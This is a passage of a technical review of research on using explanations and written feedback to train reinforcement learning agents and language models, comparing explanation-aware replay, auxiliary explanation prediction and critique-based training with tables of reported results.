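Sovrano and colleagues expected explanations to become more useful as the rules became more complex. The GridDrive results fit this expectation, but with SAC the advantage of HOW+WHY over the baseline shrinks as the rules get harder, from 114% on Easy to 69% on Medium and 21% on Hard. The TD3 results partly support the expectation, because on Hard the baseline learned nothing, while the agents with WHY and HOW+WHY learned to drive.

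### Two versions of the results

An earlier version of the paper has a table with the same rows and columns but different scores. The researchers' summary of the results is the same in both versions, and several of its statements fit only the earlier table:

| Statement in both versions | Earlier table | Final table |
|---|---|---|
| HOW+WHY gains 57% on GridDrive Medium | 57% | 45% |
| HOW+WHY gains 81% on GridDrive Hard | 81% | 58% |
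| The best explanation-aware agent loses by 0.4% on GridDrive Easy | about 0.5% | about 13% |
| SAC's baseline fails on GraphDrive Hard with sparse rewards | −0.04 | 1.15 |

In the final table, the baseline comes first with TD3 on GraphDrive Easy with sparse rewards, though only by 2.65 to 2.61. The summary, however, describes GridDrive Easy as the only task on which the baseline won.

The final score for TD3's baseline on GraphDrive Medium is probably a mistake. Its median (75.48) and range (68.09 to 80.85) are identical to those for GraphDrive Easy, which is unlikely for two separate training runs. In the earlier table, the baseline scored zero on Medium. If that is still roughly right, WHY and HOW+WHY both enabled TD3 to learn a task that it could not otherwise learn. If the printed score is right, HOW+WHY beats the baseline by only 4% and WHY scores 14% below it.

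In an earlier version of their closing discussion, Sovrano and colleagues wrote that explanations enabled TD3 to learn both Medium and Hard; in the final version, they mention only Hard. This change agrees with the printed number, but they could have based it on a table that already contained the error.

The best format also differs between the two tables. The next table shows the number of tasks on which each format had the highest score. It leaves out the agents that picked clusters at random and the TD3 results on GraphDrive Hard with sparse rewards, where every agent failed.

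| Format with the highest score | Earlier version | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1 | 2 |
| HOW | 2 | 2 |
| WHY | 7 | 2 |
| HOW+WHY | 4 | 8 |

A reader would recommend WHY based on the earlier table but HOW+WHY based on the final one. HOW+WHY beat WHY on all three GridDrive tasks in both versions, but their order reversed between versions on 9 of the 11 GraphDrive tasks.

Most of the reversals involve small differences, but other scores changed much more between the earlier and final versions. SAC's baseline on GraphDrive Easy fell from 82.18 to 65.90, a change about seven times as large as the final gap between WHY and HOW+WHY on that task. TD3 with HOW fell from 64.21 to zero on GraphDrive Easy and from 22.12 to zero on Hard, but rose from zero to 41.31 on Medium. Some of this may reflect changes to the method, since the final version adds a description of the correction for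 uneven replay. Chance could also be responsible, and we can't separate the two without repeated runs.

The evidence for adding HOW to WHY therefore comes from one algorithm in one simulator, GridDrive, where the advantage on Medium and Hard was large both times (44% and 79% in the final version). The GraphDrive evidence does not support ranking either WHY alone or the combination above the other.

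Sovrano and colleagues' more cautious argument for HOW+WHY is that it stays very close to WHY even where WHY does better. This is true of several tasks, but in the final table HOW+WHY scored 30% less than WHY with TD3 on GraphDrive Hard. It also failed with SAC on GraphDrive Hard with sparse rewards, where WHY scored 1.11. They take the consistency of HOW+WHY as a sign that explaining may involve answering more than causal questions, but the results are consistent mainly in GridDrive, so they give this conclusion limited support.

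### Sparse rewards

HOW did best on two tasks, both of them with SAC and sparse rewards. These are the final scores in the sparse version of GraphDrive:

| Ruleset and algorithm | Baseline | HOW | WHY | HOW+WHY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (SAC) | 3.57 | 3.07 | 4.82 | 4.83 |
| Medium (SAC) | 2.61 | 2.66 | 2.64 | 2.47 |
| Hard (SAC) | 1.15 | 1.53 | 1.11 | −0.09 |
| Easy (TD3) | 2.65 | −0.04 | 2.61 | 2.55 |
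| Medium (TD3) | 0.34 | −0.04 | 2.54 | 2.75 |
| Hard (TD3) | −0.03 | −0.04 | −0.04 | −0.05 |

HOW's lead of 0.05 on the Medium ruleset is negligible, as it is a twentieth of the reward for one junction. Its lead on Hard is larger, and it came first there in both versions of the paper.

Sovrano and colleagues attribute this to over-sampling penalties. Detailed labels create many clusters for penalties and few for successes, which are already scarce when rewards are sparse.

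The limits on cluster size show how large the effect could be. SAC's $\xi$ of 3 guarantees each cluster a third of an equal share of the memory. If all the agent's arrivals at new junctions fall into a single cluster, that cluster is guaranteed a sixth of the memory with HOW's two clusters, a sixtieth with WHY's 20, and a 120th with HOW+WHY's 40. HOW may also isolate the successes quite well. Once the average reward per step rises above zero, ordinary driving, which earns zero, counts as worse than average, and only arrivals at new junctions count as better.

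But TD3 does not fit this account. With sparse rewards, its HOW agents learned nothing under any ruleset, while WHY and HOW+WHY did well on Medium, where the baseline barely learned. If an imbalance between rewards and penalties were the cause, it should have hurt the more detailed labels there too. So HOW's advantage under sparse rewards is specific to SAC.

*Code accompanying the paper "Explanation-Aware Experience Replay in Rule-Dense Environments"* includes an option for this situation, which lets the program use information about the whole drive when it sorts a transition. The steps that led to a new junction could then be marked as successful even though they earned no reward themselves.

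### Picking clusters at random

To test the simplicity rule, which favours clusters with a high summed priority, Sovrano and colleagues compared it with HOW+WHY agents that picked clusters at random. On GridDrive Hard the score fell from 3.14 to 0.95, less than half of what the baseline achieved with no clusters at all. The table shows how much better the agents did with the simplicity rule than without it when rewards were dense:

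| Simulator and algorithm | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GridDrive (DQN) | −1% | +26% | +231% |
| GraphDrive (SAC) | +21% | +14% | +83% |
| GraphDrive (TD3) | +23% | +13% | +41% |

Sovrano and colleagues describe the agents without the rule as consistently inferior, which is true of 12 of the 14 tasks that any agent learned. The exceptions are GridDrive Easy, where random picking scored 14.88 against the full method's 14.70, and GraphDrive Hard with sparse rewards, where random picking with SAC scored 0.81 and the full method failed. The earlier version of the paper also has the GraphDrive Hard exception but not the GridDrive Easy one. In that version, random picking also did better with TD3 on GraphDrive Easy, scoring 101.47 against 96.66.

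They also write that the rule's benefit is proportional to the ruleset's complexity. The benefit is largest on Hard in all three rows, but in GraphDrive it is smaller on Medium than on Easy, so "proportional" is too strong.

For DQN and TD3, the rule does not prioritise common cases once the clusters are full, so it probably helps by reducing practice on what the agent already does well. On the Hard ruleset, an agent that picks at random from 40 clusters spends a fortieth of its training on each, including any it has already mastered. If most of those clusters contain penalties, it also spends most of its training on penalties, which would explain why it did worse than an agent with no clusters.

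### Causes and rules in later replay methods

Later replay methods derive causes or rules from the agent's own experience instead of using a ready-made rulebook. *ERCI*, published in 2025, looks for causes by dividing the agent's past actions into recurring segments and estimating how strongly each kind of segment affects the total reward. It then replays experience from the influential segments more often, and reduces this preference as training goes on. In a demonstration with 300 simulated attempts at overtaking, it identified four phases: preparing, moving left, accelerating and returning to the lane. The last three affected the outcome, but preparing showed no effect because it hardly varied between attempts.

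The researchers tried the method on three driving tasks and two robot-control tasks. It raised the average score by 20.7% for the DDPG algorithm and by 8.9% for another algorithm, TD3. Much of DDPG's gain came from the racetrack task, where the score rose from 20 to 33. On the other two driving tasks it rose by one point each. Combining causal strength with TD error raised the average score over ordinary prioritised replay by 24.5% for DDPG and 10.9% for TD3, although TD3 did worse on the highway task (24 against 27).

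A language model can also find the rules, as in *From Passive Reuse to Active Reasoning* (Xiao, Tang and colleagues, 2026). It periodically reads some of the agent's past episodes as text and proposes rules, for instance that a taxi must pick up its passenger before dropping them off, but it never chooses the agent's actions. The program turns the rules into logical conditions, scores how well each stored episode satisfies them, and replays high-scoring episodes more often.

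With DQN, the method earned higher final scores than uniform or prioritised replay in all six main test environments. In CoinRun, a platform game that generates new levels, it scored 5.65, compared with 3.4 for prioritised replay and 1.2 for uniform replay. The scores varied widely, often by as much as their average. The method did not always train faster. In the video game Pong, it reached a better final score than uniform replay (−7.9 against −19.6) but took more than three times as long to train.

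One weakness of explanation-aware replay is that it labels each transition separately and may discard the steps that led up to it. In one experiment, Xiao and colleagues gave the language model single transitions, partial episodes or whole episodes, and the agent performed better with each increase in context. An explanation for a reward may therefore be more useful when it also covers the events that led to the reward.

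Both methods supply something like a why-explanation, since they pick out behaviour that leads to reward. Neither group of researchers tested labels for how well the agent was doing, alone or combined with reasons, and neither compared its method with explanation-aware replay. ERCI comes closest to such a combination because it uses causal strength together with TD error, but TD error can be large whether a step went better or worse than average.

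## Training agents to predict explanations of their choices

Explanation-aware replay uses explanations to select the experiences an agent practises on, but the agent itself never processes the explanations. In *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure*, Lampinen, Roy and colleagues (2022) trained agents to also predict, in words, a description of each object they approached and the reason each choice was right or wrong. With this extra task, the agents learned to solve problems that they otherwise learned only partly or not at all. The most useful kind of explanation depended on the problem.

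### The odd-one-out task

The agent enters a room with four objects and has to pick the one that is unique in some respect. It earns 1 for the right object and nothing for any other. The objects vary in colour, texture, position and shape (or size, in the 3D version), as in this example:

| Object | Colour | Texture | Shape | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | red | striped | triangle | corner |
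| 2 | red | checked | square | centre |
| 3 | blue | checked | triangle | centre |
| 4 | blue | checked | square | corner |

Object 1 is the odd one out because it is the only striped object. An agent that looked only at the first three objects could not identify it, because among those three, object 2 is also the only square and object 3 the only blue object. The agent has to compare all four objects on every feature. The 2D version shows the room from above. In the 3D version the agent has a first-person view, so it must often compare an object in front of it with one it remembers.

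During training, the simulator supplies two kinds of explanation. A *property explanation* describes an object when the agent is close to it, before the agent makes its choice. For object 1, this would be "This is a red striped triangle in the corner". A *reward explanation* comes after the choice and names the features that made it right or wrong. This would be "Correct because it is uniquely striped" for object 1 and "Incorrect because other objects are red, checked, square or in the centre" for object 2.

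Property explanations answer a what-question. Lampinen and colleagues count them as explanations because they mention only features that matter to the task, but concede that the boundary is vague. Reward explanations answer the question "Why did I get this reward?", like Sovrano and colleagues' why-explanations. They also include an assessment of how well the agent did, but the reward already provides that. An agent that receives both kinds therefore gets "what" and "why" rather than "how" and "why".

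The two formats also overlap, because after a wrong choice the reward explanation lists every feature of the chosen object, as a property explanation would. An agent given only reward explanations still practices naming properties, mostly early in training, when it makes many mistakes.

### Prediction as an extra output

The agent's neural network has a visual part that processes the current image and a memory that combines it with earlier ones. Separate output layers use the result to choose an action, estimate the return and generate the explanation word by word. Leaving aside an image-reconstruction term that the researchers used in 2D, training minimises

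$$L = L_{\text{RL}} + \lambda L_{\text{expl}}, \qquad L_{\text{expl}} = -\sum_i \log p(w_i)$$

where $L_{\text{RL}}$ is the usual reinforcement learning loss, $w_i$ is the $i$-th word of the correct explanation and $p(w_i)$ is the probability the agent gave to that word. If the agent gives "striped" a probability of 0.01, the word adds 4.6 to the explanation loss. At a probability of 0.9 it adds only 0.1. The weight $\lambda$ was 0.033 in the basic tasks.

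Predicting "striped" requires the network to detect stripes, and predicting "uniquely striped" also requires it to compare the object with the other three. The explanation layer shares the visual part and the memory with the layer that chooses actions, so the action layer can use whatever they learn from predicting explanations. Researchers call this kind of extra prediction an *auxiliary task*. The agent gets no instructions on how to use an explanation, and it needs no explanations after training.

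The agents started with no knowledge of English, so the word "red" was arbitrary to them at first. But it recurred in many different sentences, which let the network learn it separately from the other features. The explanation loss fell well before the agents mastered the task, which fits the idea that the words made the relevant features easier to learn.

### Learning with and without explanations

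Lampinen and colleagues also designed a task in which the agent has to experiment. Each episode has four trials, and only one kind of feature, such as colour, determines the correct choice throughout. The agent is not told which. In the first three trials, it has a magic wand that can change the colour, shape or texture of one object per trial. It can make an object unique in one respect, pick it, and see whether it earns a reward. In the last trial, the wand no longer works, and three of the four objects are each unique in a different way. A correct choice in this trial earns a reward of 10 instead of 1.

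On easy levels all the objects start alike, so the agent can transform an object and then pick it. On hard levels the features come in pairs. With two red and two blue objects, for example, turning one red object blue leaves the other red one unique, so the agent must pick an object it did not transform.

These are the percentages of correct choices at the end of training. Random choice among four objects would score 25%.

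| Task | Both kinds of explanation | No explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Odd one out, 2D | 91.3 | 61.9 |
| Odd one out, 3D | 92.7 | 29.5 |
| Experimentation, easy levels | 96.9 | 24.0 |
| Experimentation, hard levels | 90.5 | 24.6 |

Agents without explanations reached 61.9% in 2D by relying on the easier features. They learned to find an object in a unique position, partly learned to find one with a unique colour, and hardly learned shape or texture. When the researchers limited the task to position and colour, explanations made no difference. When they limited it to shape and texture, explanations sped up learning, but agents without them also made some progress, unlike when easier features were available. Explanations seem to have helped by keeping the agents from settling for the easy features.

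### Property against reward explanations

The researchers then trained agents with only one kind of explanation:

| Task | Property only | Reward only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd one out, 2D | Learned | Learned | Learned much faster |
| Odd one out, 3D | About as good as both | Better than none | Learned |
| Experimentation, hard levels | No learning | Some learning | Learned fully |

Lampinen and colleagues suggest that property explanations work well in 3D because the tasks there demand memory. Predicting a description while facing an object encourages the agent to store the object's features in a usable form before it looks away. A reward explanation comes only after the choice, too late to help the agent store the features of the other objects.

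They argue that reward explanations help more in the experimentation task because these make the link between a transformation and the final reward more direct. A simpler reason is that, for this task, they also added the hidden answer to the reward explanations, as in "incorrect, the dimension is shape, and other objects are squares", but not to the property explanations. Agents with reward explanations therefore learned to predict the fact they were meant to discover by experimenting, while agents with property explanations had to work it out from rewards alone. This comparison shows that information about the hidden rule was valuable, but not that a reason given after the choice is generally better than a description given before it.

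Each single-format condition also had only two random seeds, compared with up to five for agents given both kinds of explanation or none. Two seeds are enough to show a difference as large as learning versus not learning, but they only weakly support finer rankings, such as the one in 3D. The advantage of giving both kinds was largest in the experimentation task, where the two formats contained different information.

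### What makes an explanation useful to the agent

Several control experiments tested whether the agents simply benefited from having more information or more to predict. In 2D, all the agents in the main experiment also had to reconstruct the image they saw, which contains far more detail than a sentence. Agents with this task but no explanations still did poorly, while those with explanations but no reconstruction task did well.

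Giving the agent the explanation as an input instead of a target did not help. Using it as both was worse than prediction alone, presumably because the agent could copy the explanation from its input without learning to work it out. The researchers did not test giving the agent the explanation one step after its prediction, which would have prevented copying.

They also varied how closely the explanations matched what the agent was doing. In one condition, on about 10% of steps, the agent had to predict a randomly chosen explanation that was possible in the current room, whatever it had just done. It might have to describe a blue square while standing next to a red triangle. On the basic 2D task, agents in this condition eventually did about as well as those with normal explanations, but they learned much more slowly. In the experimentation task they learned nothing. Explanations picked at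 random from all possible rooms gave no benefit in any task, so practice at producing well-formed sentences was not enough to help.

Lampinen and colleagues conclude that explanations should relate to the agent's behaviour. However, their control also made the explanations harder to predict, because the agent could not know which object the next one would describe. Some of the slowdown may come from this noise. In a fairer test, the explanations would describe an object that the agent was not dealing with but could identify, such as the one farthest away.

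Another alternative was to teach agents the properties by giving them a word such as "red" in half of the episodes and having them pick the matching object. These agents learned the odd-one-out task no better than agents given no help, even when the two tasks had separate output layers for choosing actions. Knowing the properties was apparently less useful than having to name them while solving the task.

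None of the controls replaced the sentences with plain labels, and Lampinen and colleagues acknowledge that predictions in some other form could probably work as well. The results are therefore stronger evidence that the content and timing of the explanations matter than that their wording does.

### Choosing which lesson the agent learns

In another test, the correct object during training was unique in colour, shape and texture. An agent could earn full rewards by attending to any one of these. After training, the agents faced four objects. One had a unique colour, another a unique shape and a third a unique texture.

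Agents trained without explanations chose the unique colour 55% of the time, the unique shape 24% and the unique texture 15%. Agents trained with explanations that mentioned only one kind of feature mostly chose according to that feature. Those given colour explanations chose the unique colour 95.5% of the time, those given shape explanations chose the unique shape 87.5%, and those given texture explanations chose the unique texture 86.2%.

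The explanations determined which of several rules the agent learned, all equally consistent with the rewards. This effect is different from faster learning. Designers can use it when training data leave the intended rule ambiguous, but a mistaken explainer could teach the wrong rule without any drop in training rewards to reveal the error. The test does not compare explanation formats, because the property and reward explanations both mentioned the same single feature.

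### Passing one agent's solution to another

Blakeman and Mareschal (2022), in *Generating Explanations from Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Episodic Memory*, took explanations from an agent that had already learned the task and gave them to new agents. They distinguish explaining why a decision was made from explaining what the key decisions were. Their explanations are of the second kind, like a cake recipe that lists the main steps without the chemistry of the raising agent. These could also be called "how to" explanations, since they describe how to solve a task rather than how well or by what mechanism an agent is doing it.

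The agent that supplies the explanation has a neural network and a small episodic memory, which stores situations that the network finds hard to evaluate. It combines the two estimates of a situation's value:

$$V = \beta V_{\text{memory}} + (1-\beta) V_{\text{network}}$$

The closer the current situation is to a stored one, the closer $\beta$ is to 1. After training, the agent performs the task once more while the program records which memories it uses. The program keeps those with $\beta$ above 0.5 as a short list of situations, actions taken and estimated values, in the order the agent used them. When a new agent comes close to a listed situation, it adopts the listed action and value.

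The first test used two grid worlds in which agents had to reach a goal while avoiding penalty squares. The list came from the best of 12 agents after 1,000 episodes of training. New agents that received it solved both grids in about 250 episodes, much faster than agents without it. Lists from earlier in the original agent's training also led to fast learning, but the new agents usually ended up with lower scores.

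In the second test, *mountain car*, a weak car must rock back and forth in a valley until it has enough momentum to climb out. Fifty agents with explanations earned more reward on average than 50 without, and their performance was more stable. The best agents in the two groups did about equally well, so the explanations helped more agents find a known solution but did not lead to a better one. The explanations also helped A2C, a standard algorithm with no episodic memory of its own.

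As a control, Blakeman and Mareschal gave some agents a "shuffled" explanation, a random selection of the memories used in the final run, with the same length as the real list. In the grid worlds, the shuffled explanation was only slightly worse than the real one and still much better than no explanation, but in mountain car it was far worse. Picking the right decisions therefore mattered more in the larger problem, where a few random memories cover only a small part of the possible situations.

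This control is milder than the irrelevant explanations of Lampinen and colleagues, because even a random selection contains real situations from a successful run, with a good agent's actions and values. The gain in the grid worlds may come largely from receiving any part of a finished solution. The gain also doesn't account for the training of the first agents, the best of which supplied the list. Agents that predict explanations don't receive part of a solution, because the explanations never prescribe an action.

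*RICE* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2024), a later method, also looks for an agent's key decisions but uses them to retrain the same agent. A second network learns at which steps it can replace the agent's actions with random ones without lowering the reward, and the remaining steps count as critical. The agent then resumes training, starting sometimes from a critical situation and sometimes from the normal start, with a bonus for visiting unfamiliar situations.

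Cheng and colleagues found that critical situations gave higher average scores than randomly chosen ones in all eight tasks where they compared the two. In simulated driving, the score rose from 10.3 to 17.0 with critical situations and to 11.7 with random ones. In a simulated hopping robot, the difference between critical and random situations was negligible (3,664 against 3,649). The explanations given to the training program identify when a decision mattered, but don't give a reason for it.

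### Explanation prediction after 2022

In a follow-up study, *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2023), agents learned the experimentation task by imitating an expert instead of learning from rewards. Predicting explanations again improved learning, even though the expert already demonstrated the right actions. When several features fit the demonstrations equally well, the agents again followed the feature mentioned in the explanations.

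Studies of robots that learn by imitation have had more mixed results. *Training Strategies for Efficient Embodied Reasoning* (Chen, Belkhale and colleagues, 2025) used text about plans, subtasks, movements and object locations, a mixture of "what" and "why". Training a robot's network to predict this text and its actions in the same phase of training, but in separate examples, raised success in simulation by only 1.9 percentage points. Training it on the text first and the actions afterwards raised success by 5.4 points. Supplying the text as an input during part of training, without training the network to predict it, raised success by 2.9 points.

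Chen and colleagues suspect that a network learning to reason and act at the same time may develop separate routes for each, so that what it learns from the text never affects its actions. If so, using one network for both does not guarantee the benefit that Lampinen's team found. The odd-one-out agents in the Lampinen study may have avoided the problem because they learned to predict the explanations well before they learned to choose.

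Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Without Inference Cost*, compared several ways of using reasons to train a robot to pick up and turn a bottle in simulation. A language model wrote the reasons, which described the physical causes at work in each phase of the movement. Every version below used the same human demonstrations:

| Use of text in training | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 79% |
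| Reasons as input | 71% |
| Predicting the words of the reasons | 74% |
| Matching a numerical summary of the reasons for the whole movement | 85% |
| Matching a separate summary for each phase | 90% |
| Matching a summary of a trivial instruction | 58% |

As in the earlier controls, reasons did not help as an input, and uninformative text did not help as a target. But predicting the words, which worked in the odd-one-out task, did no better than using no reasons. Each figure comes from 100 attempts, so differences of about five points could be due to chance. The best version, which matched each action to the reason for its own phase, also did best on two tasks with other movements. This fits the finding that explanations help most when they concern what the agent is doing at that moment.

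The closest successor for agents that learn from rewards is *State Trace Rationale As Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning* (Nasir, James and colleagues, 2026). Its agent explores a small grid where it may have to combine objects to make new ones, and it earns a reward only if it reaches the goal. At every step, the agent predicts a text that gives its position, the goal, the current subgoal, what it is carrying, and its last action. The text also states whether that action brought the agent closer to success, judged by the change in the agent's own estimate of the return. This statement is a how-explanation in nearly the same sense as Sovrano and colleagues' "better" and "worse".

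Across 60 tasks with 10 seeds each, the agent beat an otherwise identical agent without the text on all 15 tasks of medium difficulty and on 40% of the hard ones. The two did equally well on the easiest tasks, and neither learned the hardest, which required lining up objects to make a new object.

Nasir and colleagues then removed parts of the text on two medium tasks. Agents did badly when they predicted only the goal and subgoal, or everything except their position. They did well when they predicted only their position and last action, or everything except the last action and its effect. So agents did not need to predict whether their last action had helped, and predicting the purpose of an action was not enough by itself.

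All the versions that did well had the agent predict its position. The agent sees only a few squares in front of it, so to predict its position it has to keep track of where it has been. Property explanations may have helped in the 3D odd-one-out task for the same reason, since there too the agent had to remember what it could no longer see. A plain description was enough in these two tasks, where the main difficulty was memory, but the experimentation task required information about a hidden rule.

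## Scores, reasons and advice as feedback for language-model agents

The driving agents of Sovrano and colleagues never received the explanations that shaped their training, and the odd-one-out agents had to learn what "red" meant by predicting the word. A large language model, a program that learns to continue text from huge amounts of writing, already has most of this knowledge of language. If someone adds a comment on its mistake to its prompt (the text it responds to), it can write a better answer without further training. In *LLF-Bench*, Cheng, Kolobov and colleagues (2023) consider this the main reason learning from language feedback has only recently attracted much attention. Earlier agents would have had to learn the language along with the task.

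Feedback can help a language model in two ways. The model may use feedback in its prompt to improve an answer, or training on feedback may improve its first answers to new problems, without further feedback. The first kind of improvement doesn't guarantee the second.

### Five types of feedback

Cheng and colleagues created LLF-Bench, a collection of eight kinds of task, including navigation, poetry and robot control, in which agents learn from written feedback and never see a numerical reward. They draw on education research to distinguish five types of feedback. All five could be given on a failed attempt at a puzzle in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026).

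The model had to find the shortest path through a grid with some blocked cells. The path started in the top left corner, and the destination was one column right and three rows down, with no blocked cells in between. The model considered moving right, overlooked the open cell below, and answered that no path existed.

| Type of feedback | Example for this attempt | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Worded score | Your answer is incorrect. | How well did the agent do? |
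| Why a past action was good | Moving right was fine, because it put you in the destination's column. | Why was that good? |
| Why a past action was bad | You were wrong to stop there, because the cell below is open. | Why was that bad? |
| What to do next | From there, move down three times. | How can the agent succeed? |
| What to avoid | Don't move right a second time. | How can it avoid failing? |

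The worded score is close to Sovrano and colleagues' how-explanation, but it compares the attempt with a fixed standard instead of the agent's own average. The next two types are why-explanations. The last two are advice, or "how to", and need not include a reason.

The model's actual feedback combined the verdict, the mistake, advice to check all four directions from every cell, and the complete route. Its second answer was correct, but the model could have copied the route without learning from the mistake.

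### Reinforcement learning from text feedback

Song and colleagues wanted a model to answer correctly on its first attempt, without feedback. Their learner was a version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. A Qwen3 model about 30 times as large wrote critiques of up to 200 words, which gave hints for improvement and ended with a verdict.

Their first method, *self-distillation*, trains the model to match its own answers written after feedback. The model answers question $x$, reads a critique and writes a revised answer $y_1$. The program then adjusts the model's response to the original question alone, in the direction

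$$A\,\nabla \log \pi(y_1 \mid x), \qquad A = R(y_1) - \bar{R}_0$$

where $\pi(y_1 \mid x)$ is the probability that the model writes $y_1$ without seeing the critique, $R(y_1)$ is the reward for the revised answer, and $\bar{R}_0$ is the average reward of the first attempts at that question. A positive $A$ makes the revised answer more likely as a first answer, and a negative $A$ makes it less likely.

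Suppose 2 of 8 first attempts are correct, and all 8 revisions are. Each revision then has an $A$ of 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. A more common choice is to compare each revision with the average of the revisions, which would give 1 − 1 = 0 here, so the model would learn nothing from the critiques when they worked best.

This method is biased because the revised answers come from a model that was given the critique. An exact correction would multiply together a probability ratio for every word of the answer, which makes training erratic. Song and colleagues got better results without the correction.

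Their second method, *feedback modelling*, trains the model to predict the critique $c$ from the question $x$ and its own attempt $y$. It adds the loss $-\log p(c \mid x, y)$ to ordinary training on rewards. The odd-one-out agents similarly predicted explanations alongside their main task.

Predicting critiques should help most when success is rare. If a fraction $\varepsilon$ of attempts succeed, a score-only learner needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ attempts to reliably estimate even one component of the direction in which to adjust its parameters. Before training, Llama solved 0.1% of the Binary Matrix puzzles described below, so it would need about 1,000 attempts. With critiques, the model can learn from every failure. Song and colleagues derive this for a simplified model early in training. They prove that predicting critiques changes what the model represents, but they don't prove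 that it raises the reward.

The score-only baseline was GRPO, a standard algorithm that samples several answers to a question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. A second baseline also used GRPO but let the model read a critique and try again during training. The table shows performance on first attempts without feedback, in percent except for the stories:

| Task | Before training | Score only | Critique in prompt | Match revised answers | Predict critiques |
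|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves | 5.8 | 37.3 | 35.2 | 80.2 | 88.0 |
| Binary Matrix | 0.1 | 12.5 | 95.0 | 97.6 | 97.8 |
| Shortest Path | 3.4 | 38.5 | 38.4 | 83.0 | 90.5 |
| MATH500, trained on DAPO | 37.6 | 52.6 | 52.3 | 54.8 | 56.7 |
| MATH500, trained on DeepMath | 37.6 | 55.8 | 57.8 | 59.8 | 63.6 |
| AIME 2024, trained on DAPO | 2.5 | 5.8 | 2.5 | 8.8 | 8.3 |
| LitBench stories (out of 10) | 4.20 | 6.83 | 6.41 | 8.80 | 8.40 |

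Knights and Knaves puzzles involve working out who is lying, and Binary Matrix puzzles involve finding the distance from each grid cell to the nearest zero. MATH500 and AIME are sets of competition problems, while DAPO and DeepMath are collections of training problems. The gains over score-only training were 43 to 85 percentage points on the puzzles but only 2 to 8 in mathematics. Song and colleagues point out that the training and test puzzles were very similar, which was less true of the mathematics problems.

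Putting critiques in the prompt during training usually added little, because the model learned to use comments it would not have later. Binary Matrix was a striking exception.

Song and colleagues also tried replacing the critique with a one-sentence verdict. Self-distillation then worked worse on Knights and Knaves and MATH500, so the rest of the critique helped, but it is hard to tell which part. The critic was a much stronger model, and its instructions did not forbid it to reveal the answer. Two of the three critiques that Song and colleagues print contain the answer: the route above, and the correct total for a sum that the learner had added up wrongly. The learner could not succeed by memorising these answers, because the test used new problems, but some of the critiques taught it more by demonstration than by giving reasons.

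### Feedback as a request

In *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025) give the model feedback before it answers. Their *feedback-conditional policy* receives a question and a comment, and learns to write an answer that would earn that comment. A user who wants a good answer puts a favourable comment before the question.

In the first stage of training, an existing model answers questions, a reviewer comments on the answers, and the new model learns to reproduce each answer from the question and the comment. Ideally, this gives

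$$\pi(o \mid x, c) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(o \mid x)\; p(c \mid x, o)$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the existing model and $p(c \mid x, o)$ is the probability that answer $o$ receives comment $c$. Suppose the existing model is right 20% of the time, and the reviewer writes "correct and clear" about 90% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones. Among answers with that comment, 0.18/(0.18 + 0.04), or 82%, are right, so a model that has learned the relationship perfectly would be right 82% of the time when given that comment.

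In the second stage, the model answers new questions conditioned on favourable comments, and the reviewer comments on those answers. The model then trains on the reviewer's new comments, which may be unfavourable.

Luo and colleagues used a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters and a small GPT-5 model as the reviewer. Across five mathematics tests, the average score rose from 27.0% to 28.8% after the first stage, slightly below the 30.4% from training only on correct answers. After the second stage it reached 38.7%, compared with 38.4% for GRPO with scores from the same reviewer. On three tests of general reasoning, the new method scored 47.8% and the best score-based method scored 47.5%. On both sets of tests, the comments therefore worked about as well as scores.

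The model learned to follow the comments. It solved 68.5% of MATH500 with a favourable comment and 17.1% with a very unfavourable one. However, when the comments praised conciseness, the answers became shorter and shorter and training became unstable.

Most of these comments assess an answer without identifying a particular error. "Correct and clear; succinct and logically sound" is a score in words, covering several dimensions. The study therefore mainly compares numerical with verbal assessments and has little to do with reasons. Its title also overstates how independent the method is from scores. The researchers used correctness to select one right and one wrong answer per question for the first stage, and numerical scores to choose the favourable comments.

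For comparison, they trained a model to predict these short comments, and its average mathematics score fell to 9.1%, far below where it started. Song and colleagues' second method also trains a model to predict feedback, but it uses detailed critiques and trains on rewards at the same time.

### Verdicts and critiques on the same task

Several experiments keep the task fixed and vary only the feedback. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Critique-GRPO*, started with the 29% of training questions that a model still failed on all four attempts after reinforcement learning. They asked it to revise its answers after one of three kinds of feedback, and then trained models with each kind. The last two columns give average scores on eight tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge:

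| Feedback | Failed questions repaired | Qwen2.5-7B after training | Qwen3-8B after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best score-only method | not applicable | 42.7% | 64.5% |
| "Incorrect" | 7.1% | 44.6% | 66.0% |
| "Incorrect" and the correct final answer | 6.9% | 45.3% | 66.3% |
| Step-by-step critique | 55.4% | 47.1% | 68.3% |

With the critique, the model corrected its answers to about eight times as many questions as with the verdict. Giving it the final answer did not help at all, which is surprising because the model could have copied it. After training, the differences were much smaller, with the critique and the verdict about two points apart.

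Even that advantage may depend on the training method. For Qwen2.5, adding critique-guided revisions to the best score-only method raised the average by only 0.6 points. Selecting the better revisions added 0.7, and giving extra weight to correct but unfamiliar wording added 3.1.

A critique needs information that the model lacks. Yen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Seq@K*, tested this on specialist tasks that a grader marks against a list of requirements. They counted how many of the requirements that a first answer failed were met in the model's best later attempt:

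| What the model received after a failure | Failed requirements repaired |
|---|---|
| Nothing (a fresh attempt) | 36.5% |
| The verdict | 34.4% |
| A critique by a model that could not see the requirements | 36.8% |
| A critique by a model that could see them | 73.8% |

A language model wrote both critiques in prose, but only the informed one led to better results than starting again. In one task, a strength coach for women had to refuse a request from a player on a men's netball team and explicitly give the user's gender as the reason. More reasoning alone is unlikely to lead a model to such a requirement.

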